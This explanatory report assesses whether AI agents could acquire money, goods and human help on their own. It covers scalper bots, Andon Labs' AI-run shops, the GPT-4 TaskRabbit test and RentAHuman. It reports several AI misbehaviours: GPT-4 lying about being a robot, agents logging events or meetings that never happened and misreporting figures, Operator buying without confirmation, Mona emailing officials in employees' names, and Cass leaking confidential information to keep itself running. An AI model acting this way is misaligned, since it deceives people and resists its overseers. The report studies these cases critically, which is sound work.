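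Much of the coverage was about who is liable when a robot breaks the law. The artists had already accepted responsibility, telling The Guardian that "we are responsible for everything the bot does, as we executed the code". They based their defence on artistic freedom. The prosecutors dropped the case because of the work's public value, so they did not have to decide whether a program's random choice reduces its makers' guilt. The outcome would be little help to someone whose shopping agent bought drugs but was not part of an exhibition.

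The program could buy drugs without a harmful aim or any knowledge of drugs. If one listing in ten on a market is for drugs, a program that picks twelve listings at random has about a 72% chance of buying drugs at least once. The one-in-ten share is invented, but it shows how easily a program that picks at random can do something illegal on a market that sells illegal goods. The artists could foresee this when they chose the market, so their case differs from Krook's hypothetical one, in which the user's objective is lawful.

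The artists chose the market, the budget and the delivery address, so ZKM, a German art museum, is right only about the individual items when it describes the software as shopping "uninfluenced by the artists". The software had no purpose connecting one week's purchase to the next. A police officer who found master keys, a hidden camera and a passport scan in the same room might reasonably have suspected a planned burglary. The collection was accidental, though no seller could have known that from a single order.

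### Scalper bots

Kazemi and the artists were curious about what would arrive, whereas ticket brokers wanted particular seats before anyone else could buy them. Some brokers used scalper bots, programs that buy scarce goods in bulk for resale. A scalper bot typically watches a seller's website until the goods go on sale, then uses stored details to complete the checkout much faster than a person can type. It spreads its purchases across many accounts so that each order seems to come from a different customer within the seller's limit. A programmer can write fixed rules for all of this, so the bot doesn't need to understand what it is buying.

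Eric Schneiderman, then New York's attorney general, published a report on the ticket trade in January 2016. In *Prepared Statement for the Record*, submitted to a US Senate subcommittee that September, Schneiderman (2016) said that bots had two huge advantages over people, their extreme speed and their ability to carry out thousands of transactions at once. One bot bought more than 1,000 tickets for a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden within a minute. Another bot user bought 520 tickets for a Beyoncé concert in Brooklyn in three minutes. The three biggest users together bought more than 140,000 tickets for New York events over three years.

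The bot bought exactly 1,012 U2 tickets in that minute, and the limit was four per customer, according to ABA Journal's *New York AG says ticket sales for concerts, sporting events*. Staying within the limit would have taken at least 253 orders, equivalent to about 250 people each checking out once in that minute. Resellers got about 15,000 U2 tickets the same day. Schneiderman's statement attributes those purchases to one bot, but ABA Journal attributes them to several brokers.

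Ticket bots changed who got tickets and how much fans paid, but not how many seats there were. Resellers charged on average 50% more than face value. Schneiderman found that venues and promoters also contributed to the shortage by holding back, on average, half of all tickets for industry insiders, holders of certain credit cards and other groups. For two Justin Bieber concerts in 2012, only 2,000 seats in an 18,000-seat arena were available in the public sale. Bots do more damage to smaller public sales, since a bot that buys 1,000 tickets takes half of a 2,000-ticket sale but only about 6% of an 18,000-ticket sale.

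Resellers also used bots to buy limited-edition trainers and, during the shortages that began in 2020, new games consoles. These purchases are closer to the deliveries that the sufficiency argument depends on, because somebody has to pack and carry a console, while a concert ticket may be only a code on a phone. However, the best official figures are about tickets, as is the law Congress passed against such bots.

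### The BOTS Act and the people behind the accounts

New York had imposed civil penalties for using ticket bots since 2010, but many resellers kept using them. Schneiderman's office found messages in which one reseller said he would stop only if he risked criminal charges. Schneiderman argued that profits from states where bots were legal paid for the fines in states where they weren't, and he urged Congress to pass a federal law. In April 2016 six ticket sellers agreed to pay New York a total of $2.7 million and stop using bots, as Morris (2016) reported in Fortune.

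Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act later that year. The Act makes it illegal to get around the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or keep online sales in order. It also bans knowingly selling tickets obtained this way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, and the states enforce it.

The first federal cases came more than four years later, in January 2021, when three New York brokers settled claims that they had used bots to get past tests meant to block nonhuman visitors and buy thousands of tickets. They had also allegedly used hundreds of credit cards and accounts in the names of relatives, friends and invented people. The penalties came to $31.6 million, but the brokers had to pay only about $3.7 million if they met certain conditions, according to figures in the Department of Justice's *Justice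 Department and FTC Announce First Enforcement Actions*. One of the brokers, Just In Time Tickets, was also one of the six that settled with New York in 2016.

The cases of 2025 and 2026 are more surprising because they mainly involve human buyers. In July 2026 the broker Elite Events settled claims that it had employed hundreds of workers, many of them abroad, to buy tickets for more than 2,400 events under false or borrowed identities. The penalty was more than $10.7 million, but the firm and its owners had to pay only $300,000 because they could not afford the rest, the FTC announced. In October 2026 the Justice Department sued another broker, REPS & Company, after a referral from the FTC. The government alleges that REPS has spent more than $1.3 billion on 18.5 million tickets since 2022 and that most of its buyers worked in the Philippines, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues ticket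 broker for allegedly violating purchase limits*.

The FTC sued a third broker, Key Investment Group, in August 2025, alleging that it had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy at least 379,776 tickets in just over a year. The company has argued that the Act does not apply to it because it does not use bots, but a federal judge in Maryland rejected that argument and refused to dismiss the suit (Koenig, 2026, *FTC's BOTS Suit Survives Because Law Not Just About Bots*). The Act bans getting around the controls, whether a person or a program does it.

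Each of the three suits gives an example of how a broker allegedly divided a large purchase among many accounts:

| Concert | Broker | Accounts | Tickets | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | Key Investment Group | 49 | 273 | 5.6 |
| Metallica | Elite Events | 75 | 277 | 3.7 |
| Beyoncé | REPS | about 1,300 | 7,624 | 5.9 |

The Taylor Swift and Metallica concerts both had a limit of six tickets per customer. On average, each account looked like a customer buying for a few friends, and a seller checking one order at a time would have found nothing wrong. Sellers such as Ticketmaster try to link orders by comparing payment cards, phone numbers and internet addresses, and the brokers allegedly spent much of their effort avoiding such matches.

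If the allegations are right, a large broker could do without automated buying if it had enough accounts and payment cards. Bots made buying faster and cheaper, but identities that passed the sellers' checks mattered at least as much. A language-model agent would need such identities too, and reasoning better than a 2014 ticket bot would not by itself get it a thousand customer accounts.

Sellers may also have little reason to stop such orders. The FTC has sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, for allegedly enabling scalpers and profiting from illegal resale. In September 2026, a judge allowed the case to continue (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Live Nation says the FTC is distorting the Act and punishing Ticketmaster for other people's abuse. The FTC answered in November that the companies cannot escape the suit by blaming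 unnamed scalpers (Bolado, 2026, *FTC Says Live Nation Can't Duck Suit By Blaming Scalpers*). No court has decided who is right, but if the FTC is, a seller may recognise a suspicious buyer and still accept the order because the sale earns it money.

### What people supplied

People provided nearly everything that made these purchases possible, apart from the clicking:

| | Kazemi's program | Random Darknet Shopper | Scalper bots |
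|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Gift cards worth $50 a month | $100 in bitcoin a week | The broker's cards |
| Account | One that Kazemi opened | The artists' access to Agora | Many that the broker created or bought |
| Delivery | To Kazemi | To the artists | To the broker |
| What to buy | Random, from books, films and music | Random, from one market | Whatever the broker expected to resell |

These programs' purchases support step 1 of the sufficiency argument, that physical work is for sale to remote customers, but only for goods that somebody already makes and stocks. Nobody had to adapt a warehouse or a postal service for the programs. The evidence doesn't extend to commissioning something new, which involves describing it, answering questions about it and checking the result. A program that buys at random cannot do any of that, so its success doesn't show whether a language model can.

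These cases also offer some support for step 3, which requires that nobody recognises and stops the order. The drugs reached the gallery, and thousands of ticket orders passed as ordinary ones. But the Swiss authorities intervened once the pills were on public display, and American investigators eventually reconstructed years of purchases. The secrecy lasted long enough for a delivery or a resale, but an agent would need much more time to build a factory.

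Scalper bots are weak evidence for step 2, the claim that an agent can obtain money, because an agent with no money could not start a ticket resale business, however quickly it could check out. One broker that Schneiderman investigated used bots and had more than $40 million in annual revenue, but it had to choose the business and pay for the tickets before selling any. Key Investment Group allegedly spent nearly $57 million on tickets and resold some of them for about $64 million.

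These programs provide no evidence about step 4, lasting power that no longer depends on people. None of them could get money on its own, replace a blocked account without a person's help or decide that it needed something. Kazemi's program ordered books and CDs until its gift card was empty, then stopped until he bought another.

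## Language-model agents that run shops and buy stock

Unlike Kazemi's program, a shop can pay for its next delivery if it sells its goods for more than it paid. Running a shop is a better test than making a single purchase of whether an agent can keep a physical operation going. The agent has to choose stock, set prices, reorder in time, deal with customers, arrange for people to do the physical work, and handle unsold stock left by its earlier mistakes.

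Nearly all the public evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that builds and studies businesses run by AI, starting with a shop that sold goods from a refrigerator.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In early 2025 Andon and Anthropic put Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, it was instructed to make a profit from a starting balance and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices, chat with customers, email wholesalers and ask Andon's staff to restock the fridge for an hourly fee.

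The email tool could not send real emails, though, and Andon played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The first phase therefore tested whether a model could decide what a shop should sell, but not whether it could buy from suppliers outside the experiment.

Claudius quickly found suppliers of unusual goods, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused orders for sensitive items. It was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most sharply after Claudius bought a large batch of cubes to sell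 for less than it had paid.

Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods. When someone pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to drop the codes, but started offering them again within days.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It later recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. An agent that runs for weeks relies on its notes to keep track of what has happened, so an invented entry can mislead it long afterwards.

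Anthropic thought better tools and newer models would fix many of these problems, and its *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that tried both. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment from customers before ordering. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

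Anthropic gives much of the credit to procedures. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, which made prices higher and waits longer, but also more realistic. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after its arrival, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. One of its messages understated the gap between a $15,000 revenue target and $2,649.20 in sales by about $64. Both agents ran on the same model, so the supervisor shared many of Claudius's weaknesses.

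People still had to step in. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that American law forbids it. Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee convinced it, without evidence, that a colleague had won an election to run the business. Claudius also could not pay suppliers itself, because Anthropic wanted a person to check every purchase. Some of the improvement came from Andon's spending, as tungsten cubes became much easier to sell at a profit after Andon bought a laser-etching machine to engrave them.

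Anthropic also lent the set-up to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The journalists persuaded the agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, Il Sole 24 Ore reported.

Andon's founder, Lukas Petersson, told Fortune in June 2026 that he doubted humans could run the vending machine much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Anthropic had been less positive six months earlier, when it concluded that the agents needed "a great deal of human support" to move goods and to get out of trouble with customers.

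Fortune ran its own test before that conference. About 25 journalists asked an Andon agent called Vendo to obtain supplies, and tried to make it fail. Vendo refused to buy firearms and was not fooled by a forged letter on hotel notepaper, so it was harder to trick than Claudius had been. But it could not keep track of dozens of requests at once. It recorded purchases it had not made, then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time.

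### Andon Market

Andon Market opened on 1 April 2026 in Cow Hollow, a wealthy part of San Francisco. It sells books, candles, prints, games and branded clothing. Its manager is Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's models. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Andon gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna can also use an email account, a phone line and the shop's security cameras.

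An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be a tenant, so Andon signed the three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Andon also obtained the permits, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

Luna found painters on Yelp, briefed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also commissioned a muralist, set up refuse collection and had a security company install an alarm system. At one point it tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the San Francisco shop. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* reports that local artists negotiated directly with Luna over which of their works the shop would display and on what terms.

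Luna advertised for staff on the job site Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes with its camera off. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Andon formally employs everyone Luna selects and guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon sort out the wages.

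Luna scheduled nobody to work on opening day, SFist (2026) reported. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle and understaffed the busy weekend shifts until Andon's team discussed it with the agent. It charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. According to Moneywise, Luna explained in a phone interview with NBC why a certain brand of tea suited the shop, although the shop does not sell tea, and emailed a correction within minutes.

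Luna was much better than Claudius at refusing discounts. A customer who tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie told Axios that Luna would not lower the price or reveal its profit margins. But firm prices do not help much if they are too high, and an employee has said that much of the stock comes from Amazon, where customers can presumably find it too.

### The dismissal

TIME reported on 14 August 2026 that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (Perrigo, 2026, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*). Andon called it the first case it knew of in which an AI boss had fired a person.

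Luna had written a rule in its staff handbook that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and continued lateness would lead to dismissal, according to a Japanese summary by TechFeed. But the handbook later dropped out of the information the agent was working from. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months without taking the step the rule required, and it formally logged only six of the 17 late arrivals.

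Eventually staff at Andon told Luna to search its stored notes for policies and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna first recommended a formal warning, then "parting ways", according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Staff reviewed that recommendation and carried it out. Luna proposed replacing the employee with a candidate who had missed their first interview and may not have been qualified.

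Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, remarked that the founders seemed to have led the agent, Luna, to its decision, which seems right. The episode shows that a language model can assess an employee against a written rule when asked, but Luna had failed for months to raise the matter. A newer model did not clearly fix this. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged this as "no issue".

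Petersson drew the reassuring lesson that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. But he also worries about AI bosses being too ruthless. He said that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that the more ruthless models made more money in Andon's tests. Some of the shop's employees described reporting to an algorithm as "nauseating" and "disgusting".

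### A café in Stockholm

Andon also leased a café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April 2026 under Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Baristas make and serve the coffee, and Mona handles almost everything else. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported that the café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in its first two weeks.

By early May, sales at the café run by the AI agent Mona had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 of the original budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Mona had spent some of the money on food the café could not use. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and when staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of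 Shame, according to Andon's account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

Mona also sent emails to city regulators in the names of two employees. This is more serious than the eggs, because an official who trusts such an email may hold the employee to something they never wrote. Petersson said the café later passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

In all four operations the agent supplied decisions and messages, and its principal supplied almost everything that required a body, a bank or a signature:

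| Operation | What the agent did | What its principal supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Chose stock and prices, answered customers, requested orders | Starting money, premises, the wholesaler, restocking |
| Project Vend, second phase | The same, and compared real suppliers and collected payments | Approval and payment of every purchase, restocking, rescue from bad deals |
| Andon Market | Ordered stock, found contractors, selected staff, set prices and shifts | $100,000, the card, the lease and permits, formal employment, the final step of the dismissal |
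| Andon Café | Ordered stock, recruited baristas, wrote to officials | The lease and the budget |

Even for the middle column, "alone" needs some qualification. Software compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon when Luna breaks a rule. Andon has stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law unless the employees watched for it, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

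### Agents that shop for their users

Most people who use a buying agent want it to do errands rather than run a shop. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites through its own browser, to find cheap eggs. Operator bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and fees, without asking him, although OpenAI had designed it to seek confirmation before purchases.

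By November 2026 there were several such products. Loosemore (2026) tried four personal agents in *User research with AI Agents to disprove a hypothesis*: Meta's Muse, Claude Duet, Instinct and OpenClaw. If a user asks for help with a change of address, these agents search the user's email for messages from government offices to learn which ones the user deals with, then look up how to notify each one. Developers of the payment systems behind such agents have added approvals and spending limits that might have helped Operator's user.

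An agent with access to a user's money and inbox still lacks the user's legal identity. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, gave six assistants a simulated passenger who had missed the deadline for a £350 train refund and would do nothing further to help. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* reports that all six wrote to the passenger's bank, sending 152 messages in total, but none managed to open a dispute. Much of the correspondence was about identity checks that only the passenger could complete. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, including 50 to one member of parliament's office, while Claude Opus 5.5 sent eight in twelve weeks.

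Vals AI ran each model once, in one scenario, so the test is a poor basis for ranking the models. It is better evidence that an agent can't get past a bank through persistence alone.

### Has any agent earned its keep?

An agent pays for itself if its sales cover all its costs, including the computing that runs it. None of the operations described here has clearly done so.

Andon Market is the furthest from breaking even. By September, after about five months, it had taken in roughly $20,000, and its balance had fallen from $100,000 to about $61,000. Its takings averaged about $130 a day, around a quarter of the roughly $500 a day that Luna had calculated in the spring that the shop needed to break even. When the shop opened, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. A visitor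 in September found no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises an SFGATE article.

The fall in the balance probably understates the loss. The shop started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and had $61,200 left, so it spent about $59,000. Five months' rent ($37,500) and Anthropic's bill to Andon for running the models (about $20,000) come to about $57,500, which would leave $1,500 for five months of stock, painters and wages. Andon must therefore have paid some costs from other funds. This fits what the store lead, Felix Johnson, told Axios, that Anthropic and Andon would cover rent and operations for three years. The shop's revenue would only just have covered the bill for the models, even with no other costs.

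In Project Vend's second phase, goods mostly sold for more than they cost, and most weeks ended in profit. But the customers worked upstairs from the fridge, and the shop didn't have to pay $7,500 a month in rent or attract passers-by. Anthropic's account does not list the cost of the models among the shop's expenses. The sums were also small. Andon's seven vending machines had taken a little over $14,000 in total by August 2025, which Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes as sales, not profit.

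Some experiments make the agent's survival depend on its earnings. In one by the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry, an agent called Cass tried to raise money by selling mugs, according to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026). Cass also gave out confidential information to try to keep itself running, according to the headline of the magazine's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026). The magazine treats the case as a lesson in bad incentives. The attempt to sell mugs does not show that an agent can support itself. The leak is more worrying, because an agent under pressure to earn may use whatever it has access to, including its principal's secrets.

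The platform iLands applies similar pressure to many agents at once. Its agents sell small pieces of work for tokens and go dormant when the tokens run out. In August and September 2026 they sent a burst of emails asking strangers for jobs. One offered a San Francisco radio station a story, saying it was "an AI agent, days old". According to KALW's *An AI agent pitched our newsroom a story* (2026), the cause was apparently faulty code that made the agents treat their tokens as nearly gone. The emails show that an agent will look for paid work when its instructions reward it, but they don't show that it can find any.

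### Buying help and making money

Step 1 of the sufficiency argument is that remote customers can buy physical work. Luna's purchases extend the evidence for this beyond the boxed goods that earlier bots bought. Luna had to describe what it wanted to painters, a muralist, an alarm company and job applicants, and answer their questions. The work was ordinary, though, and the painters already knew how to paint, so Luna's success is still not evidence that an agent could commission something new.

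The lease illustrates how much step 1 currently depends on a principal. Luna could choose what went on the walls only because Andon had signed for the building. An agent without a company behind it would need a human ally, as Karnofsky imagines, or a false identity.

These cases give little support to step 2, that the agent can obtain money. The agents mostly spent their principals' money, and sometimes gave it away. They did not make up for this by persuading people either, since in Project Vend a few office workers persuaded the agent to give up its stock.

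There are reasons not to make too much of this failure. Shops are a slow way to make money, and many run by people lose money in their first months. A language model might do far better selling software or text, which need no physical stock. The models also improved quickly. Claudius gave away tungsten cubes, and about a year later Luna refused to bargain over a hoodie. Anthropic suspects that many of the bad decisions came from training the models to be helpful. If so, an agent that tried less hard to please customers might keep more of its money, and Petersson reports that this happened in his tests.

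### How far one company's shops can be generalised

Andon Labs set up every shop described here, and it has an interest in showing that agents can run them without human help. *Andon Labs*, the company's page on the website of its investor Y Combinator, advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that human oversight provides "a mirage". Petersson told Fortune's audience that agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker. Yet Andon's staff reminded Luna of its handbook, reviewed the dismissal and corrected Luna's breaches of employment law. The reports of human help are probably the most reliable part of the record, since they weaken the company's own claim.

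Publicity distorts the results too. Barmann called the shop a marketing tool for the start-up behind it, and some customers visit because they have heard that an AI runs it, which brings in money that an ordinary candle shop would not get. An absurd order of eggs also gets Andon more coverage than a sensible one, so the company benefits more from impressive results and funny failures than from uneventful weeks.

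An independent reader also has trouble separating Luna's decisions from those of Andon's staff. Some commenters on Hacker News asked for logs that would show who decided what. In reply, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, said that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day and takes broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board", but it offered examples selected by the agent instead of logs. Sources also disagree about which model runs Luna. Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, TechFeed names Opus 4.8, and News Anyway says Fable 5 was in charge in July. All three may be right about different months, since Andon had promised to switch to better models as they came out, but in that case readers cannot tell from these accounts how well any one model manages a shop.

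The largest gap in the evidence is that no human manager was given the same street, budget and publicity, so it is unclear how much of the nearly $39,000 loss came from the agent's decisions and how much from opening a gift shop in an expensive city. Petersson says vending machines are ready for agents now, and he expects agents to be able to replace the staff of a company like Walmart in about two years and those of a health care provider in about five. He attributes the difference to regulation and the unpredictability of physical work, not to the models' intelligence, which is close to what sceptics such as Lee have argued.

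## Agents that hire people or persuade them to act

The staff at Andon Market take instructions from an agent, but a company signed their contracts and guarantees their wages. An agent acting without its principal's help would have to find strangers to do physical tasks and either pay them or persuade them to work for free. The best-known case of a language model recruiting a stranger dates from 2023, and people often exaggerate it.

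### The TaskRabbit worker

Before OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether the model could get money and help for itself. In one test, it faced a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. GPT-4 planned to use 2Captcha, a service that pays people to solve these puzzles, but it needed an account. It wrote a job advertisement for TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, offering $20 to someone who would open one.

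The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see. The worker then provided the results, as Cox reported in Vice.

ARC's testers did much of the other work. ARC's record shows that they gave the model a TaskRabbit account, an email address, a phone number, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 could not operate a browser, so a researcher typed, clicked and took screenshots on its instructions. The testers also suggested using TaskRabbit and later reminded the model that it could ask a person for help, but they did not suggest the lie.

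Later accounts often leave out everything the testers did. The blog post *Modern-day Ghost Stories* quotes one that describes the model as able to hire a human through TaskRabbit and then lie about it. The blogger wondered how a program that could not solve a CAPTCHA had paid anyone, and found the answer in ARC's six-page record. An earlier post on the same blog, *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, blames ARC for the misunderstanding.

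Futurism wrongly reported that GPT-4 "was prompted" to hide that it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and the decision to hide was part of the reasoning it produced.

The test is therefore good evidence that a 2023 model could invent a suitable lie at the right moment without being asked to, but poor evidence that it could hire anybody. Browsing agents no longer need a researcher to type for them, but they would still need to obtain an account, a name and money.

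The worker's behaviour may be the more lasting finding. Step 3 of the sufficiency argument requires that nobody recognises and stops the agent's orders. Here the worker correctly suspected that the customer was a program, asked, and accepted the first plausible answer. But this was one person doing a small job, and the worker did not suspect that the job was harmful.

### Hiring through RentAHuman

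The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman in February 2026. Unlike TaskRabbit, which was built for people, it was meant for agents from the start. An agent can connect to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving language models access to outside tools.

Pkg Stats' *RentAHuman MCP Server* reproduces the company's instructions. An agent can register with a name and an email address, without needing a person's approval. It can then search people's profiles by skill and price, read their reviews and send them messages. It can hire someone directly or post a "bounty", a public listing for up to 500 workers, and choose among the applicants.

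According to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, customers say in advance what proof of the work they want, such as a photograph, and check it before releasing the payment from escrow. An unhappy customer can open a dispute, which freezes the money until the company's staff decide. In one type of job, the worker receives the money automatically if the customer does nothing after the deadline.

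Payment is the step most likely to involve a person on the hiring side. Standard accounts receive a link to a Stripe checkout page, and for some bookings the instructions specify that the "operator pays to confirm". Large corporate customers pay after the job. The site used cryptocurrency when it opened, and API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a directory entry for programmers, still lists a dollar-linked cryptocurrency as a payment option. An agent with a funded wallet or a card could presumably complete the whole process alone.

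A program can get an account on RentAHuman far more easily than a bank account, and getting money is a bigger obstacle for the customer than proving identity. This fits what happened in the shops, where agents spent their principals' funds.

In its first days, RentAHuman claimed more than 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents, or roughly 1,000 workers per agent, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. Wilkins, writing in Futurism, attributed the rush of workers to a terrible job market. By December 2026 the site advertised more than 787,000 profiles. Creating a profile takes little effort, so this number measures how many people were curious or looking for work, not how many had done any.

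### Two counts of the listings

Two studies have counted what customers posted. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, by Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, covers every active public listing they could retrieve on 20 February 2026. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman.

| | February study | May study |
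|---|---|---|
| Listings studied | 303 | 779, after removing advertisements and similar posts |
| What marked a listing as an agent's | It arrived through an API or MCP | The requester's label was "agent" or "bot" |
| Listings with that mark | 99 (32.7%) | 72 (9.2%) |
| Who posted them | 28 account identifiers | 20 displayed names |

The two studies classified listings differently, so their figures don't show that the agents' share fell from a third to a tenth. Mehta and Deshkumar looked at the technical route by which a listing reached the site, while YeckehZaare looked at a label that the user or the platform had chosen. In February, 300 of the 303 listings had the label "human", including all 99 that came through automated channels, so someone counting by label that month would have found no agents.

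Neither method can show that an agent acted on its own initiative, because a person can write a short script that posts jobs through an API, or choose the label "agent" for fun. Mehta and Deshkumar found signs that software did the posting, such as an account that posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, and listings with instructions for workers to send results straight to a program. These signs don't show whether a person or the software decided to post the jobs.

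For the sufficiency argument, it matters most whether the user or the agent had the idea to hire someone. An agent that hires someone to hold a sign because a user told it to has only saved the user a little work. If an agent pursuing a wider goal notices that it needs a person and finds one, it has done something closer to what Yudkowsky and Karnofsky describe. In *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), Liteplo says that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

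A few of the February listings might be of the second kind. An account named "Cursor Agent", apparently running inside a programming tool, posted seven software and design jobs, and Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that the developer may not have known about them. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining "I need a body", and 31 people applied. That listing may well have been a joke. Semafor, citing WIRED, reported a better example, in which an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to bring more. Here an agent's own observation led to a physical effect, though someone had already given it the task and, presumably, the means to pay.

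In October 2026 a person stood in a Budapest square for two hours, for a fee of $70, with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". Pérez Colomé reported that the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler had offered the money because he wanted to try the platform, so the sign was at most partly true.

### From applications to finished jobs

Many people were willing to work. Mehta and Deshkumar give 50,953 applications in their text but 29,953 in a table, and do not explain the difference. The lower figure comes to about 99 applications per listing, but a few very popular jobs raise that average, and the median was 29. Customers offered a median of $25 per worker. Nobody has published figures for what workers received.

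Far fewer jobs seem to have gone ahead. The 303 listings had room for 12,049 workers, and customers had filled between 0.8% and 2.4% of those places. The range reflects inconsistent figures in the study, here too. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no place filled. A customer can close a listing without hiring anyone, so a "completed" status isn't evidence that any work was done. Semafor's report of more than 11,000 job ads that month probably counted places for workers rather than listings, because RentAHuman's homepage showed 12,049 "total bounties" on the day of the study. In the May sample, customers had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings.

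Many of the jobs would not have had any physical effect. In February, only 14 listings required the worker to be on site. YeckehZaare had people read each listing and found that 48.5% involved some physical action. These figures measure different things, since someone can photograph their own kitchen without travelling. Among listings with an agent or bot label, 75% involved physical action, against 44.7% of those with a human label. One would expect this if agents hire people for things they can't do themselves. But YeckehZaare calls the pattern a hypothesis, because he noticed it only after looking at the data and the agent-labelled listings came from so few names.

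Some workers report that they did what was asked and were not paid. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes trying to earn money on the site for two days and making "not a single cent". A researcher on the February study applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot. The customer never accepted the application, so no payment was due, but still gained a follower. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that customers do this systematically and cite the 35 unfilled "completed" listings. Customers who were merely testing a new website and lost interest could also have left such listings, so the suspicion is plausible but unproven.

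In March 2026 a diver named Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez released a lobster into the sea and filmed its first steps on the ocean floor, a $270 job from a bot called Klawfman. He later complained that he had worked for two days without pay. According to Futurism, the people behind the bot said that they had sent the money and that the platform might be at fault. Futurism adds that the job was not strictly automated. The diver had released the lobster whether or not he was paid. A customer who doesn't pay can still obtain a physical effect, at least until workers learn to avoid that customer, and a bad reputation may do little to deter an agent that can register a new account with a name and an email address.

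Others did get paid. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* includes a worker's post from the first week announcing a payment, and Weiler's sign-holder received the $70. So the site sometimes works for small errands. Liteplo says the jobs are basic because the company is focusing on tasks anyone can do.

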